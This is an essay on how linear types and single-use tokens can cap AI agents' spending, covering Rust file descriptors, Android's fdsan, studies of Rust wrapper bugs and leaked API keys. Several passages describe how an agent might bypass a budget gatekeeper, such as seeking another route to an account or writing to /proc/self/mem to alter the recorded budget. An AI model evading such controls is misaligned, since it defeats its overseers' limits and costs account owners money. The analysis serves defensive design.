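# When a linear token and the external resource it represents come apart

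## What a linear type guarantees, and what it leaves to the outside world

A linear type is a programming-language type whose values a program must use exactly once. An affine type relaxes the rule to at most once. The compiler enforces either rule before the program runs by counting the places where the code uses each value and rejecting code with the wrong count. The name comes from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard published in 1987. Haskell's main compiler and Idris 2 support linear types, and Rust's ownership rules make many of its values affine.

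For ordinary data there is little reason to count uses, since nothing goes wrong when a program reads the number 7 twice. The rule earns its keep when a value stands for something outside the program, such as an open file, permission to send one email, or fifty dollars of a spending limit. Call such a value a token, and the thing it stands for its referent. (Companies that sell language models also use the word "token" for the units of text they bill for; those are "model tokens" below.)

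A linear type restricts how a program uses a token. Whether it also restricts the resource the token represents depends on facts about the outside world that no compiler can inspect. This gap is old, but it matters more now that developers let AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions, spend money and change live systems. Budgets and single-use permissions are obvious ways to limit such an agent, and linear tokens are an obvious way to express them in code.

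### One file, several handles

The documentation of Austral, a language with a linear type system, explains the idea with files. A program opens a file, writes to it any number of times and closes it. In most languages the compiler does not enforce that order, so a programmer can forget to close the file, write to it after closing it, or close it twice. These mistakes are rare in a ten-line program but become common once a program stores its open files in data structures and closes them far from where it opened them.

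In the linear version, `open` takes a file name and returns a handle, a token the program uses to operate on a resource. `write` takes a handle and some text, uses up the handle, and returns another. `close` uses up the last handle and returns nothing.

```
h0 = open("log.txt")
h1 = write(h0, "first line")
h2 = write(h1, "second line")
close(h2)
```

The code uses each of the three handles once, so the compiler accepts it. The compiler would reject a second `close(h2)` because it would use `h2` twice. It would also reject a write to `h0` at the end, because the first `write` already used `h0`. If the programmer deletes the last line, `h2` goes unused, which a linear checker rejects but an affine one accepts.

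This checking does not involve the file itself. On a Unix-like system, a program refers to an open file by a small whole number, such as 3, and `h0`, `h1` and `h2` all wrap the same number. (Rust's file types wrap such a number too.) Austral's documentation puts "new" in quotation marks because only the type checker treats the handle that `write` returns as new, and the handle still refers to the same file. Spiwack, Kiss and colleagues (2026), who are trying to make linear Haskell less tedious to write, describe arrays in the same way. The array remains the same array, and each operation gives it another name so that the compiler can track the references.

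Linear types turn all three file errors into compile-time errors and add no checks to the finished program. The same method works for network connections, databases and memory that the programmer manages by hand. *Linear Haskell* (Bernardy, Boespflug and colleagues, 2018) describes how linear types can also make programs faster. If a program holds the only reference to an array, it can overwrite an element in place in a single step instead of copying the whole array. Austral's documentation also uses linear types for permissions. A linear `Terminal` value represents permission to use the terminal, and code without that value cannot write to the screen.

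Linear types also help concurrent programs. If two workers share an ordinary counter that shows $50 left, they can both read it and then each spend $50. A linear token for that $50 has only one owner at a time, so this race cannot happen within one program.

### Where the guarantee comes from

In Linear Haskell, a function is linear if its argument is consumed exactly once whenever its result is consumed exactly once. Consuming a number or a pointer means evaluating it. Consuming a pair means taking it apart and consuming both halves. A function that swaps the halves of a pair is therefore linear, but one that turns (a, b) into (a, a) is not, because it uses a twice and drops b.

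That definition restricts what a function does with its argument, but not which arguments it may receive. Bernardy and colleagues warn that a linear function cannot assume it holds the only pointer to the value it works on. An ordinary, non-linear function can pass the same value to a linear function twice, and the code will still compile.

Uniqueness has to come from the code that creates the values rather than from the linear type. Spiwack and colleagues show how this can fail with a constructor that makes an array and returns it. An ordinary function can put the result into both halves of a pair, and the program can then free the memory through one half and write to it through the other. Linear Haskell's array library prevents this by having the caller supply a function that must treat its argument linearly. The library runs that function on a fresh array, and no reference that would let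 the program change the array survives the call.

*Linear Types*, the proposal that added the feature to GHC, Haskell's main compiler, states that resource safety is a property of interfaces that use linear types carefully, not of linear types themselves. Users of such an interface must still trust the code that implements it. The proposal also notes that a linear function may run forever or throw an exception, in which case it need not consume its argument. For any program that can crash, the guarantee therefore weakens from "exactly once" to "at most once". This may leave files open, but it is harmless for spending limits.

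### Five premises for a spending limit

The compiler proves that no program run consumes a token twice. The owner of an account wants a guarantee that the total cost of everything done to the account stays within a limit B. An effect is anything that uses up or changes the referent, such as a charge, a write, or a message sent. A referent's issuer is whatever creates tokens for it. Deriving the owner's guarantee from the compiler's takes five premises.

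1. Complete mediation: every effect on the referent passes through the check that consumes a token.
2. Current reference: when the program uses the token, it still names the referent for which the issuer created it.
3. Linearity: no two effects consume the same token.
4. Sound valuation: an effect never costs more than the value of its token.
5. Bounded issue: the values of all the tokens that the issuer ever creates for the referent, refunds included, add up to at most B.

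The proof is short. Write c(e) for the cost of an effect e, t(e) for the token it consumed, and v(t) for the value of a token t, which is never negative. Complete mediation says that t(e) exists for every effect on the referent. Current reference puts t(e) among the tokens that the issuer created for this referent and no other. Linearity makes the tokens of different effects different. Then

Σ c(e) ≤ Σ v(t(e)) ≤ Σ v(t) ≤ B,

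where the first two sums run over all effects and the third over all tokens for the referent. The first inequality is sound valuation. The second holds because the consumed tokens are distinct members of the full set, and the unspent ones cannot make the sum smaller. The third is bounded issue.

Linearity supplies one of the five premises, and capping spending requires only its guarantee that a token is used at most once. An affine type provides that guarantee, and it is enough even if a crash destroys an unspent token, because the loss lowers the total. The guarantee that a token is used at least once matters when somebody needs the leftover money back or the file closed.

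Premise 5 needs care when programs split tokens. If a $100 token becomes two $50 tokens, the sum should count the halves instead of the whole, since the whole was never spent on an effect. But a compiler that only counts uses would also accept a `split` function that took one $100 token and returned two $100 tokens. Whoever writes `split` has to get the subtraction right and reject a split into $150 and -$50. The linear type then prevents the correctly split tokens from being duplicated.

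### A hundred dollars in two tokens

Suppose an agent may spend $100 from a prepaid account. The issuer creates two tokens worth $50 each. A gate in the program takes a token, places one order for up to $50, and returns a receipt. If all five premises hold, the agent can place at most two $50 orders, for a total of $100.

Without linear or affine types, linearity is the easiest premise to break. For example, a programmer might pass the first token to two workers, who each place an order. The second token pays for a third order, and the account is down $150. With linear or affine types, the compiler rejects this program, which helps because people write this kind of bug by accident. But it still accepts every program in the cases below, each of which breaks only one of the other four premises.

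Complete mediation fails when an effect reaches the account without passing through the gate. In one case, somebody has pasted the account's secret key into a script that runs elsewhere, and the script orders $70 worth of goods. Inside the program, the gate has consumed two tokens, once each, as the type requires, but the account has lost $170, including the script's $70. "The secret leaked" and "the agent found another way in" both describe this failure. An automatic retry can cause it more subtly. The gate consumes a token and sends an order, the network software receives no reply and sends the order again, and the shop fills both. The program has consumed only one token, so the second order has no token of its own.

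Bounded issue fails when the issuer loses its record of the tokens it has already created. Suppose an agent spends its $100 budget using two tokens, and then the program restarts. The issuer reads "budget: $100" from a settings file and creates two new tokens. The agent spends those too, bringing the total to $200. All four tokens are distinct values, and the program used each one once. When people say a permission was "reissued", bounded issue is the premise that failed.

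Sound valuation can fail in ordinary use. If the gate estimates that an order will cost at most $50, but the shop adds shipping and tax and bills $80, two orders cost $160 rather than the expected maximum of $100. This can happen even though the type checker counts the tokens correctly, because the amount assigned to each token was too low.

A failure of current reference does not always raise the total. Suppose the second token wraps account number 7, which belonged to the agent's owner when the issuer created the token. Before the agent uses it, the owner closes the account and the provider gives number 7 to another customer. The gate consumes the token and charges $50 to the new customer. The owner has lost only $50, well under the limit, but the new customer never authorised any spending, so the right limit for that account was zero.

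Each of these examples breaks one premise while the other four hold, so none of the five is redundant. The failures also compound. If there are four tokens instead of two, and each is used to pay for an $80 order, the total is $320.

There is some comfort in how the bound fails, at least for three of them. Let k be the largest ratio of an effect's true cost to the value of its token, X the value of the tokens issued beyond B, and U the spending that never passed the gate. Then, as long as linearity and current reference hold,

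total cost ≤ k(B + X) + U.

With k = 1.6, X = $100 and U = $70, the worst case is $390, which is a poor budget but still a guarantee if somebody can vouch for the three numbers. Usually k and X are easier to vouch for, because prices have published maximums and an issuer can keep a permanent record of what it has created. U is harder because spending with a copied key has no limit unless the provider imposes one.

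### Gatekeepers, and why budgets suit long sequences of actions

A gatekeeper checks each action an AI agent tries to take in the world and allows it only if it meets stated conditions. The idea comes from work on "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification.

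*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the British research funder ARIA, proposes a much broader guarantee than a budget check. Its gatekeeper is itself an AI, meant to understand the real-world consequences of an agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. People would build it with the help of frontier models, which would help write the world model and search for proofs. Human teams would audit the world model, and a small, formally verified program would check the proofs. The guarantee would cover everything that happens from start to finish, for every starting condition in a large family. One sample specification puts the probability that the agent harms someone who would otherwise have been unharmed below one in ten thousand.

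That plan has since become less promising. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before. The programme has moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building verification tools, and now aims to make society more resilient.

A budget gate is a smaller, related mechanism that needs no international agreement. Its specification is a single inequality, total cost at most B, and its verifier is a type checker plus the short proof above. The remaining assumptions belong to the world model: that no path leads around the gate, that number 7 is still the same account, and that the price list is right. Ammann observes that as machines do more of the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that people need to audit both. For a budget gate,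 those assumptions are the four premises that linearity does not supply.

Budgets are useful because they limit the total across many actions. An agent may take thousands of actions in one job, and a gate that checks each action separately can approve all of them and still let through a bad total. For example, a cap of $5 per purchase permits $5,000 over a thousand purchases. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how people build and test agents, lists this as an open problem because each step can be safe locally while the plan as a whole accumulates unacceptable risk. A budget carries only the amount left from one step to the next, so the proof doesn't depend on how many actions there were, what order they came in, or why the agent chose them.

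So the bound holds equally for competent, confused and hostile agents, provided the premises hold for all three. One of those premises, complete mediation, might depend on the agent's motives, even though the proof does not. A confused agent will rarely stumble on a second route to the account, but a capable agent under pressure to finish a task may look for one.

Formal verification can prove some of what is needed here. *Containment Verification* (2026) leaves the AI unverified and proves properties of the ordinary software between the AI and the outside world. It models the AI as a procedure with no body that might return any action, and uses Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, to show that the surrounding software enforces its safety rules for every such action. A proof of this kind could plausibly establish that all of the agent's actions inside the framework pass through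 the gate and that the issuer's arithmetic is correct, which are large parts of complete mediation and bounded issue. The proof applies only within the boundary that somebody modelled, so it does not cover the key in the script elsewhere.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, describes a similar limit for its own version of the gate. Even a sound gate that no agent can bypass guarantees only the policies and conditions in its model. It doesn't rule out unmodelled state, stale evidence (much like the account number that changed hands), bugs in the checker or equipment that fails to do as instructed.

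Money is also easier to budget than risk, but a budget could in principle count risk. Each action would use up an amount equal to an upper bound on the probability that it causes harm, given everything that has happened so far. The sum of these amounts would then bound the probability that any of the actions causes harm. At one in ten million per action, a limit of one in ten thousand allows a thousand actions. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) pursues the same goal with a different calculation. Its monitor uses the agent's history of actions and data accesses to compute a cautious upper bound on the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state. According to the paper, a simple threshold lets harmful actions through if it is high and blocks safe ones if it is low.

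When tokens measure risk instead of money, the assumption to worry about is that the gate estimates risk correctly. If a $50 token pays for an $80 order, the bill arrives and somebody can correct the price. But if the gate estimates an action's risk at one in ten million when it is really one in ten thousand, the action will almost always turn out fine, and nothing in the record will show that the estimate was a thousand times too low.

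## File descriptors in Rust: an owned handle and a reusable number

Unix-like operating systems keep a table of open files for each process, or running program. A file descriptor is a row number in that table. When a program opens a file, the system fills the lowest free row and returns its number. Closing the file frees the row, so the next file or network connection the program opens may get the same number. Rows 0, 1 and 2 normally hold standard input, standard output and the error stream, so a small program's first file usually gets number 3.

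POSIX, the standard for these systems, requires each new descriptor to take the lowest free number, so numbers are routinely reused. A busy server can reuse the number 3 for a new resource many times a second. This makes file descriptors the easiest place to observe failures of current reference, and Rust's developers have documented in unusual detail how Rust's types handle them.

### Writing through a stale number

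A program can move one of Rust's `File` values but not copy it, and Rust closes the descriptor inside when the value goes out of use. RFC 3128, the proposal that brought "I/O safety" to Rust, includes an example that gets around this protection. Here it is with a write added at the end:

```
let file = File::create("data.txt")?;        // the system returns 3
let raw = file.as_raw_fd();                  // raw is the plain integer 3
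drop(file);                                  // closes 3
let another = File::create("another.txt")?;  // the system returns 3 again
let mut stale = unsafe { File::from_raw_fd(raw) };
stale.write_all(b"for data.txt")?;           // goes into another.txt
```

The program obeys the affine rule because it gives up `file` once, at `drop`, and never uses it again. But `as_raw_fd` copies the number out of the handle without using up the handle, and the program may keep that number indefinitely because an integer is ordinary data. According to Rust's documentation for the method, the number is guaranteed to be valid only while the original object exists.

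The block has a second bug at its end, where `another` and `stale` both go out of scope and each closes descriptor 3. If another thread opens a file between the two closes, that file will probably get number 3, and the second close will shut it.

Facebook's *Debugging file corruption on iOS* (2014) describes a bug of the first kind in the company's iOS app. The app's database kept getting corrupted, and months of reading crash reports had not explained why. The engineers suspected that another part of the app was writing to the database file, so they opened a decoy file just before the real one and checked what was written to it. The stray bytes came from the network code. One layer had closed a network connection while the encryption layer still held the raw number, and the system then gave that number to the database. The fix halved the app's crash rate.

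Reusing a descriptor number can also cause problems when no stale copy exists. SQLite's documentation describes a program that opened a database file as descriptor 2, which is normally standard error. The program then wrote an error message to descriptor 2 and overwrote part of the database. Since version 3.8.1, SQLite has refused to use low-numbered descriptors for database files.

### What `OwnedFd` promises

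The word `unsafe` in the example marks an operation whose conditions the compiler cannot check, so the programmer must ensure they hold. Rust already required it for `from_raw_fd` before RFC 3128, but many library functions accepted any value with an `as_raw_fd` method, including plain integers. Safe code could still call `do_some_io(&7)` and operate on whatever was open as descriptor 7.

The proposal closes the loophole with two types. An `OwnedFd` owns a descriptor and closes it when dropped. A `BorrowedFd` gives temporary access, and the compiler checks that it does not outlast the owner. Library functions can require a value that owns or borrows a descriptor, so callers cannot pass a bare integer such as 7. At run time both types are just the integer, so they need no extra storage.

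Rust's *owned.rs*, the source file that defines `OwnedFd` and its borrowed counterpart, guarantees that nobody else will close an `OwnedFd`'s descriptor, and that nobody will close a borrowed one while the borrow lasts. Current reference needs this guarantee because a number changes its referent only after somebody closes it, or when somebody calls `dup2`, a system call that closes a chosen number and attaches it to something else. If only the owner can do either, the number keeps its referent for as long as the owner holds it. The Unix page of Rust's *Module io* likewise allows a safe interface to let a borrower make any system call except `close`, and except `dup2` or its variant `dup3` with the borrowed number as the target.

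The promise depends on every caller of `from_raw_fd` making sure that the descriptor is open, that the new handle can take ownership of it, and that it needs no cleanup beyond closing. One incorrect call can break the promise for the whole program, because all the code in a process shares one descriptor table.

This was also the main argument for extending `unsafe` to descriptors. Until then, Rust's `unsafe` had been reserved for memory errors and was not a general warning label. RFC 3128 argues that stray descriptors share the property that makes memory errors special, which is that nobody can bound what a piece of code might do without reading the rest of the program. Stray descriptors can even cause memory errors, when a program maps a file into its memory and another part of the program shrinks the file. The alternative was to treat descriptors as plain data, which on Unix would not by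 itself have led to memory errors. But this would have saved little work, because most Rust code never handles raw descriptors.

RFC 3128 defines a valid operation as one on a number that the operating system explicitly returned, within the lifetime the system associates with it. If a program correctly guesses that the next descriptor will be 3, using that guess is still invalid because the system didn't return it to the program. The RFC leaves open what connects a resource's lifetime to a number, and whether every integer equal to 3 has that connection.

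Adoption has been gradual. Rust's current documentation concedes that existing libraries often still let safe code operate on raw descriptors.

### Duplicates, other processes and `/proc/self/mem`

Owning a descriptor is different from owning the file. Each row of the table points to an operating system object called an open file description, which records, among other things, the current position in the file. Several rows can point to the same description. Safe code can call `try_clone` to get a second `OwnedFd` for the same description. If two threads hold one each and the first reads 100 bytes, the second thread's next read will start 100 bytes further on.

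RFC 3128 compared `OwnedFd` to `Box`, Rust's pointer with a single owner. The current documentation compares it to `Arc`, which lets any number of owners share an object and frees it when the last owner is dropped. According to Rust's *Module io*, the standard library has no descriptor type that guarantees a single reference, although somebody could write one. Suppose a programmer treats an `OwnedFd` as the only permission to write to a log. Calling `try_clone` creates a second permission, and the type checker accepts both. Of the five premises, linearity and current reference hold, but bounded issue fails.

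Owning a file descriptor also doesn't stop other processes from opening the same file by name and changing it, and the types in the first program won't reflect the change. This matters most when a program maps a file into memory with the system call `mmap` and reads it like an array. Rust normally assumes that nothing modifies an array while it is being read, but a second process can change the mapped file at any moment. A programmer who offers such a mapping to safe code has to prevent those changes by other means.

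One gap is `/proc/self/mem`, a Linux file that gives a process read and write access to its own memory. A program written entirely in safe Rust can open it by name and overwrite any value there, including a variable that the compiler treats as immutable. Rust's developers explicitly say that their guarantees cover what the program itself can do, and they count `/proc/self/mem` as an outside entity, along with the files under `/proc/self/fd`, debugging tools and people with physical access to the machine. This holds even when the program is the one operating the outside entity. Blocking these routes requires a sandbox, which the standard library does not provide.

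The decision seems hard to avoid, because opening a file takes an arbitrary path and the alternative would be to mark the ordinary way of opening files as unsafe. But suppose a gatekeeper written in safe Rust writes files on behalf of an AI agent and accepts any path and position. The agent could ask it to write to `/proc/self/mem` and change the gatekeeper's record of the remaining budget. The program would still be sound by Rust's definition, but complete mediation would have failed. The remedy would be to restrict the paths the gatekeeper accepts.

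### Exceptions: leaks and double closes

An exception leaves the path on which the type checker counted uses and jumps to a handler elsewhere, so code that appears to close a file may never reach the close. borretti.me's *Linear Types and Exceptions*, an essay from the work on Austral, describes two ways this can go wrong.

Suppose a program opens a file, writes to it and then throws an exception before the handle's last use. The code uses each handle once, so it passes the checker, but the exception leaves the file open. The natural fix is to close the file in the exception handler. But if the main code closes the file and then throws, the handler closes it a second time. By then its descriptor number may belong to another file, and the second close can close that file instead, which is a more dangerous bug than the leak.

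The most drastic remedy is to end the whole process and let the operating system close everything. Ending only the current task is less drastic, but its files stay open, and a server that does this often enough will run out of descriptors. According to the essay, both are unsound, though acceptable for errors that really cannot happen, and there is a risk that programmers may keep widening their idea of "cannot happen".

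A language can also omit exceptions and have functions return errors as ordinary values. The compiler can then follow every path and count uses on each. But adding two numbers can overflow and reading an array can go out of bounds, so even simple operations need error branches, which clutter the code. Proving at compile time that these errors never occur would remove the clutter, but such proofs are hard to automate. Several designs described in the essay compromise by stopping the program for bugs such as overflow and returning values for errors that a correct program should expect.

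PacLang++, an experimental language for processing network packets, keeps exceptions and has each one carry the unused linear values to the handler. This works well unless two places throw the same exception with different values left unused. The essay suggests marking the values that might be missing as optional.

Rust uses an affine type with a destructor, a cleanup function that the compiler calls for any value the program leaves unused. If an error unwinds pending function calls, Rust runs the destructors as it unwinds, so the files get closed. The drawback is that the compiler also silently cleans up a value the programmer forgot to use.

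Spiwack (2020), in *On linear types and exceptions*, defends a library solution for Haskell in which a resource manager tracks what the program has acquired and releases whatever remains if an exception occurs. Handlers cannot take linear values from the code that failed, which rules out the double close in the essay's example. Spiwack objects to calling this system affine, because an affine function may leave a resource unreleased until the entire computation ends. The objection is fair for bare affine types but weaker for Rust, where the destructor normally runs as soon as the value goes out of scope.

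Congard, Munch-Maccagnoni and Douence (2025), in *Linear Effects, Exceptions, and Resource Safety*, describe destructors mathematically. They model the available resources as a list. Acquiring a resource takes an item off the list, and releasing it puts the item back. Their language with exceptions allows a program to discard a value because discarding it runs its destructor. They prove that a well-typed program ends with the same items on the list as it started with, perhaps in a different order, so it has released everything it acquired and nothing twice, even after an error.

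The model has no operation for using a resource between acquiring and releasing it, so it does not cover a write through a stale number. It also assumes that a release never fails, which real systems do not guarantee. A signal can interrupt `close`, and older versions of POSIX did not specify whether the descriptor was then open or closed. If the first call did close the descriptor, a retry may close another file that has since been given the same number. Rust's destructor therefore calls `close` once and ignores any error, which risks a rare leak but avoids closing the wrong file.

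### fdsan: checking the owner at run time

Rust's compiler can enforce ownership only within Rust code. An Android app may run Java and C++ in the same process with a shared descriptor table, so a compile-time rule in one language won't protect the other. Android's *fdsan* (file descriptor sanitizer) checks ownership while the program runs.

Android's C library keeps a 64-bit tag for each descriptor. Eight bits give the kind of owner, and the other 56 identify the owner, usually by its address in memory. Code that closes a tagged descriptor has to pass the same tag, and an ordinary `close` is treated as passing zero. If the tags differ, Android logs a warning at API level 29 and, by default, aborts the program from level 30 on.

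The fdsan documentation gives an example of a double close. Thread one opens a file, receives number 123 and closes it. Thread two opens a log and also receives 123. Thread one then closes 123 again by mistake, and thread two's next write fails although its code is correct. If thread two has tagged its descriptor, fdsan detects the error at thread one's second `close`, because that call supplies a tag of zero, which doesn't match thread two's tag in the table.

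Detection depends on how many descriptors carry tags. If thread two had left its descriptor untagged, the mistaken close would have succeeded. Partial tagging can also make fdsan report the wrong thread. In another example, an offender closes a bystander's untagged descriptor, and a third thread then receives the same number and tags it. When the bystander closes what it still takes to be its own file, fdsan reports the bystander.

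The tags also don't protect reads and writes. In the source code that Android (2018) published, fdsan compares tags only when a program closes a descriptor or transfers its ownership. fdsan's documentation cites the Facebook bug as a double close, but Facebook's own account describes a stale write with no wrong close. If that account is right, fdsan would probably not have caught the bug.

Android keeps the tags in the process that holds the descriptors, so code that calls the operating system directly, without going through the C library, also bypasses the check. Apache's *lib fdsan*, a version for the small operating system NuttX, instead reads and sets the tag through the descriptor itself. Neither version checks at the file itself who is writing to it. Some storage systems compare an ownership number at the resource before accepting a write, a design that is also relevant to refunded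 budgets.

### Counts of defects at the boundary

Android's documentation gives no figure for how many bugs fdsan has caught. Better counts exist for a related problem, Rust libraries that wrap C or C++ code. Like `OwnedFd`, these libraries use types to express a rule that the underlying code does not enforce. Getting this wrong often causes undefined behaviour, meaning that the language no longer limits what the program may do. The two studies below count defects found, but they do not estimate how often such wrappers fail in general or measure descriptor reuse.

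*A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich, 2024) tested packages from Rust's public repository with a tool that follows a program from Rust into C and back. From a snapshot of all 125,804 packages, it kept those that compiled without help, came with tests and included foreign code that the tool could interpret. This left 9,130 tests from 957 packages. The tests revealed 46 distinct defects in 37 packages, about 4% of the packages tested. Three of the defects were in packages with more than 10,000 downloads a day.

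Those tests use each library as its developers intended, so the study provides little evidence about unexpected uses. The count also depends on the definition of a violation. Many of the defects broke Rust's proposed rules on when two pointers may refer to the same memory, and those rules are not final. Of the 90 tests that violated the older version of those rules, 59 were legal under the newer one.

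Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, had AI agents read each Rust wrapper together with the C or C++ code beneath it, identify the rule the wrapper failed to enforce, and write a program that broke the rule. In a library for secure remote logins, for example, a function returns a piece of text, and calling the function again frees the memory that holds the text. The compiler allows the second call, so a program with no `unsafe` blocks can then read freed memory. This is much the same mistake as keeping a file descriptor after closing it.

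In 16 widely used packages, the agents found 225 cases of undefined behaviour, 23 places where a wrapper behaved differently from the library underneath, and 36 unsafe functions whose documented conditions were incomplete. Each package had between 3 and 61 findings. Independent agents reran the demonstration programs for all but eight of the 284 findings. Momeu and Sen had reported 83 of the findings to maintainers, who had fixed 26. A separate audit of the Linux kernel's Rust code produced 15 more findings, and the kernel's memory checker confirmed eight of them.

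That is about 14 cases of undefined behaviour per package, against one defect for every 21 packages in McCormack and colleagues' sample. Most of the gap probably comes from how the packages were chosen and searched. Momeu and Sen picked 16 prominent wrappers, some around very large C libraries, and wrote programs designed to break them. Their figure can't be projected onto other packages, and these 16 may contain more cases than they found. When they audited one package 24 times, 15 of the 51 previously unpublished defects appeared in only one audit. `from_raw_fd` is an unsafe function protected only by the conditions on its use. The agents were poor at spotting incomplete conditions of this kind, even when asked to look, so the 36 may be an undercount.

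Formal proof can shift this boundary but doesn't remove it. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems whose developers had proved them correct, and still found bugs, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code. They too were looking for bugs rather than sampling at random.

The search by AI agents is the more relevant evidence for a gatekeeper, because an agent trying to get past the gate can search as Momeu and Sen's auditors did, for a median of under $50 per package.

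## API keys: a secret that can be copied outside the program

An API key is a string that a company's servers accept as permission to use a service. A program sends the key with each request, and the provider bills the account that the key belongs to. The Rust-style program below takes some care with one:

```
let key = ApiKey::new(env::var("SHOP_KEY")?);  // copies the string from the environment
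let client = Client::new(key);                 // moves the key into the client
client.place_order(&order)?;                   // sends the string to the shop
```

`ApiKey` is a move-only type, so the compiler rejects any use of `key` after the second line. In a large program, a reviewer can then find all the code that can spend money with that value by reading only the client. If the type also omits the usual printing methods, a line that prints all the program's settings can't put the key in a log.

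But the first line only copies the string. The original stays in the environment (the settings a program receives when it starts), where any other function can read it and build a second `ApiKey`. There are also copies outside the program. The setting came from a configuration file, which somebody may have backed up or committed to a code repository. A proxy may have logged a request containing the key. A build tool may have put the string into a script that every visitor to a website downloads.

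Requests sent with these outside copies bypass the program's gate, so complete mediation fails and the spending counts towards U in the earlier bound.

### Why the provider cannot tell the copies apart

An API key works from any machine, unlike a file descriptor number, which means nothing outside its own process. The provider looks the string up in its records and finds an account. Every copy is identical, so the provider can't tell from the string whether it came from the program or from a log. Engineers call this a bearer credential because anyone who has it can use it. According to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*, a standard key ties a request to a project for billing but does not identify the caller. Keys are unrestricted by default, and an unrestricted key works for "anyone from anywhere".

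The provider sees other evidence, such as the network address of each request. Addresses can help it guess that a key has leaked, but not which copy is the rightful one. Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* describes a leaked key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, that attackers tried from five addresses within 150 minutes. A customer who runs one program on five rented servers produces the same pattern.

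### Live keys on public web pages

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) give the best measurement of API keys copied outside the program. They searched landing pages from the September 2025 crawl of HTTP Archive, a project that loads popular websites in a browser and stores everything the browser receives. TruffleHog, an open-source tool that recognises keys by their format, found about 2 million candidate keys for 14 providers.

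Most candidates were not keys. GitHub's pattern matches any string of 40 hexadecimal characters, which web pages use for many other purposes, and only about one GitHub candidate in 16,000 was live. To find the live keys, the researchers sent each provider a harmless request. For AWS, they used a call that returns the key's account number. They checked only whether the provider accepted the key and stored none of the returned data. This left 1,748 live keys, including 283 for AWS, 277 for the payment company Stripe, 186 for Telegram and 181 for OpenAI.

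The 119 live GitHub keys gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private, and a single key accounted for 3,496. One AWS key belonged to a bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system.

The paper's "10M" websites are 11.9 million hostnames (such as shop.example.com), or 9.3 million domains (such as example.com). The paper reports exposures on 9,804 websites, but that figure adds up 14 separate counts, one per provider, so a site that exposes both an AWS key and a Stripe key counts twice. The number of affected domains is 5,693, or about one in 1,600 of the 9.3 million.

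Even that rate depends heavily on a few shared scripts. AWS and SendGrid, an email service, account for 7,591 of the 9,804. Scripts from two outside hosts, likr.tw and bestfreecdn.com, account for 6,385 cases of exposure, and the likr.tw cases came from a single key in a script that many sites load. The count of 1,748 distinct keys therefore better indicates how many owners lost control of a key than either count of sites does.

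JavaScript files held 84% of the exposures, and 62% of those were in bundles, which are files that a build tool makes by combining a site's scripts. Bundles therefore account for about half of all exposures. The researchers describe these exposures in their abstract as existing only in bundles, and argue that a scan of the source code would miss them. However, they recognised bundles by marks that tools such as Webpack leave in their output and did not compare the bundles with the source code, so some of these keys may have been in both.

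The owners' explanations do support the mechanism, though. Forty owners gave a cause, and eight of them blamed bundling. In one case, the source code referred to a key by the name of an environment variable, and a plugin replaced every such name with its value, including private values that the browser never needed. In another, a developer gave a private key a variable name beginning with `PUBLIC_`, so the build tool published the key. No rule about how many times the source code uses a value would have caught either mistake, because the copying happened during the build.

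The count of 1,748 exposed keys is a lower bound. TruffleHog found 557 types of credential, but the researchers tested only 14 providers. They looked only at landing pages and could miss keys that a site encrypts or assembles from pieces. One owner admitted to scrambling keys so that scanners would not flag them.

The study gives no leak rate per key, because nobody outside the providers knows how many keys exist. It found 277 live keys for Stripe and 66 for Slack, but the difference may only mean that more websites use Stripe. Not every exposure is a mistake. One company deliberately publishes an AWS key that can only add records to a single data stream, and accepts that a stranger could submit junk and run up the company's costs.

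Demir and colleagues traced the keys back through earlier crawls and found that they had been public for 12 months on average, with a range of one to 60 months. The typical leak may be much shorter. The sample includes only keys that were still live in September 2025, so a key that its owner revoked within a week had little chance of being included. The standard deviation is also larger than the mean, at 14 months, so a minority of very old exposures probably pulls the average up.

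### Removal and revocation

The researchers then sent the owners 9,746 emails. More than half bounced, but the researchers reached 1,729 sites, 71% of those they tried. They asked each owner to take the key off the page and revoke it, which means telling the provider to stop accepting it.

| | Day 0 | Day 14 | Day 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still on a page | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys the provider still accepted | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

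Within two weeks, owners removed half of the keys but revoked only 26%. The two rows have different totals, probably because three providers blocked the researchers' address during the validity checks. There was no control group, but before the emails only about 10% of keys disappeared in their first month, so the emails very likely made a difference.

Removing a key from a page leaves every earlier copy working. Those copies are easy to find; the researchers got the keys from an archive. Some owners may have thought removal was enough, while others may have left a key active because revoking it would have broken several programs that used it.

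AWS keys account for 122 of the 310 revocations, while Telegram and Bitly, a link-shortening service, account for one each. The 122 are 55% of the AWS keys tested, which implies a total of about 220. Excluding AWS, the overall revocation rate falls to roughly 20%. AWS customers may not have revoked all 122 keys themselves, because Demir and colleagues also contacted AWS, which may have disabled some of them.

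By day 172, more keys had become invalid, but the number of keys on public pages had risen again. The researchers think that owners accidentally republished keys they had removed. A misconfigured bundler would do this at the next release. Some pages may also have failed to load properly on day 14.

### Why software alone cannot make a string single-use

No software can make a key destroy itself after one use in a way that leaves copies useless, as Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum explain in *One-Time Programs* (2008). Suppose a program holds a secret, answers one request and then erases itself. Its owner can copy all the files before the first run, let the original erase itself, and then run the copy. The copy starts in the same state as the original did, so no instruction inside it can detect that this is the second run. Hiding a counter in the files doesn't help, because the owner copies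 that too.

A linear type is no way around this, because the copy begins a new run.

The paper's solution adds a very small piece of hardware called a one-time memory, which stores two secret keys, k₀ and k₁, and one bit that starts at 0. The user sends the device a choice, 0 or 1. If the stored bit is 0, the device sets it to 1 and returns the chosen key. Otherwise, it returns an error. The device never reads the other key, so an attacker who can observe every memory cell the device touches learns nothing about that key. Anyone may read the stored bit, but it must be impossible to reset.

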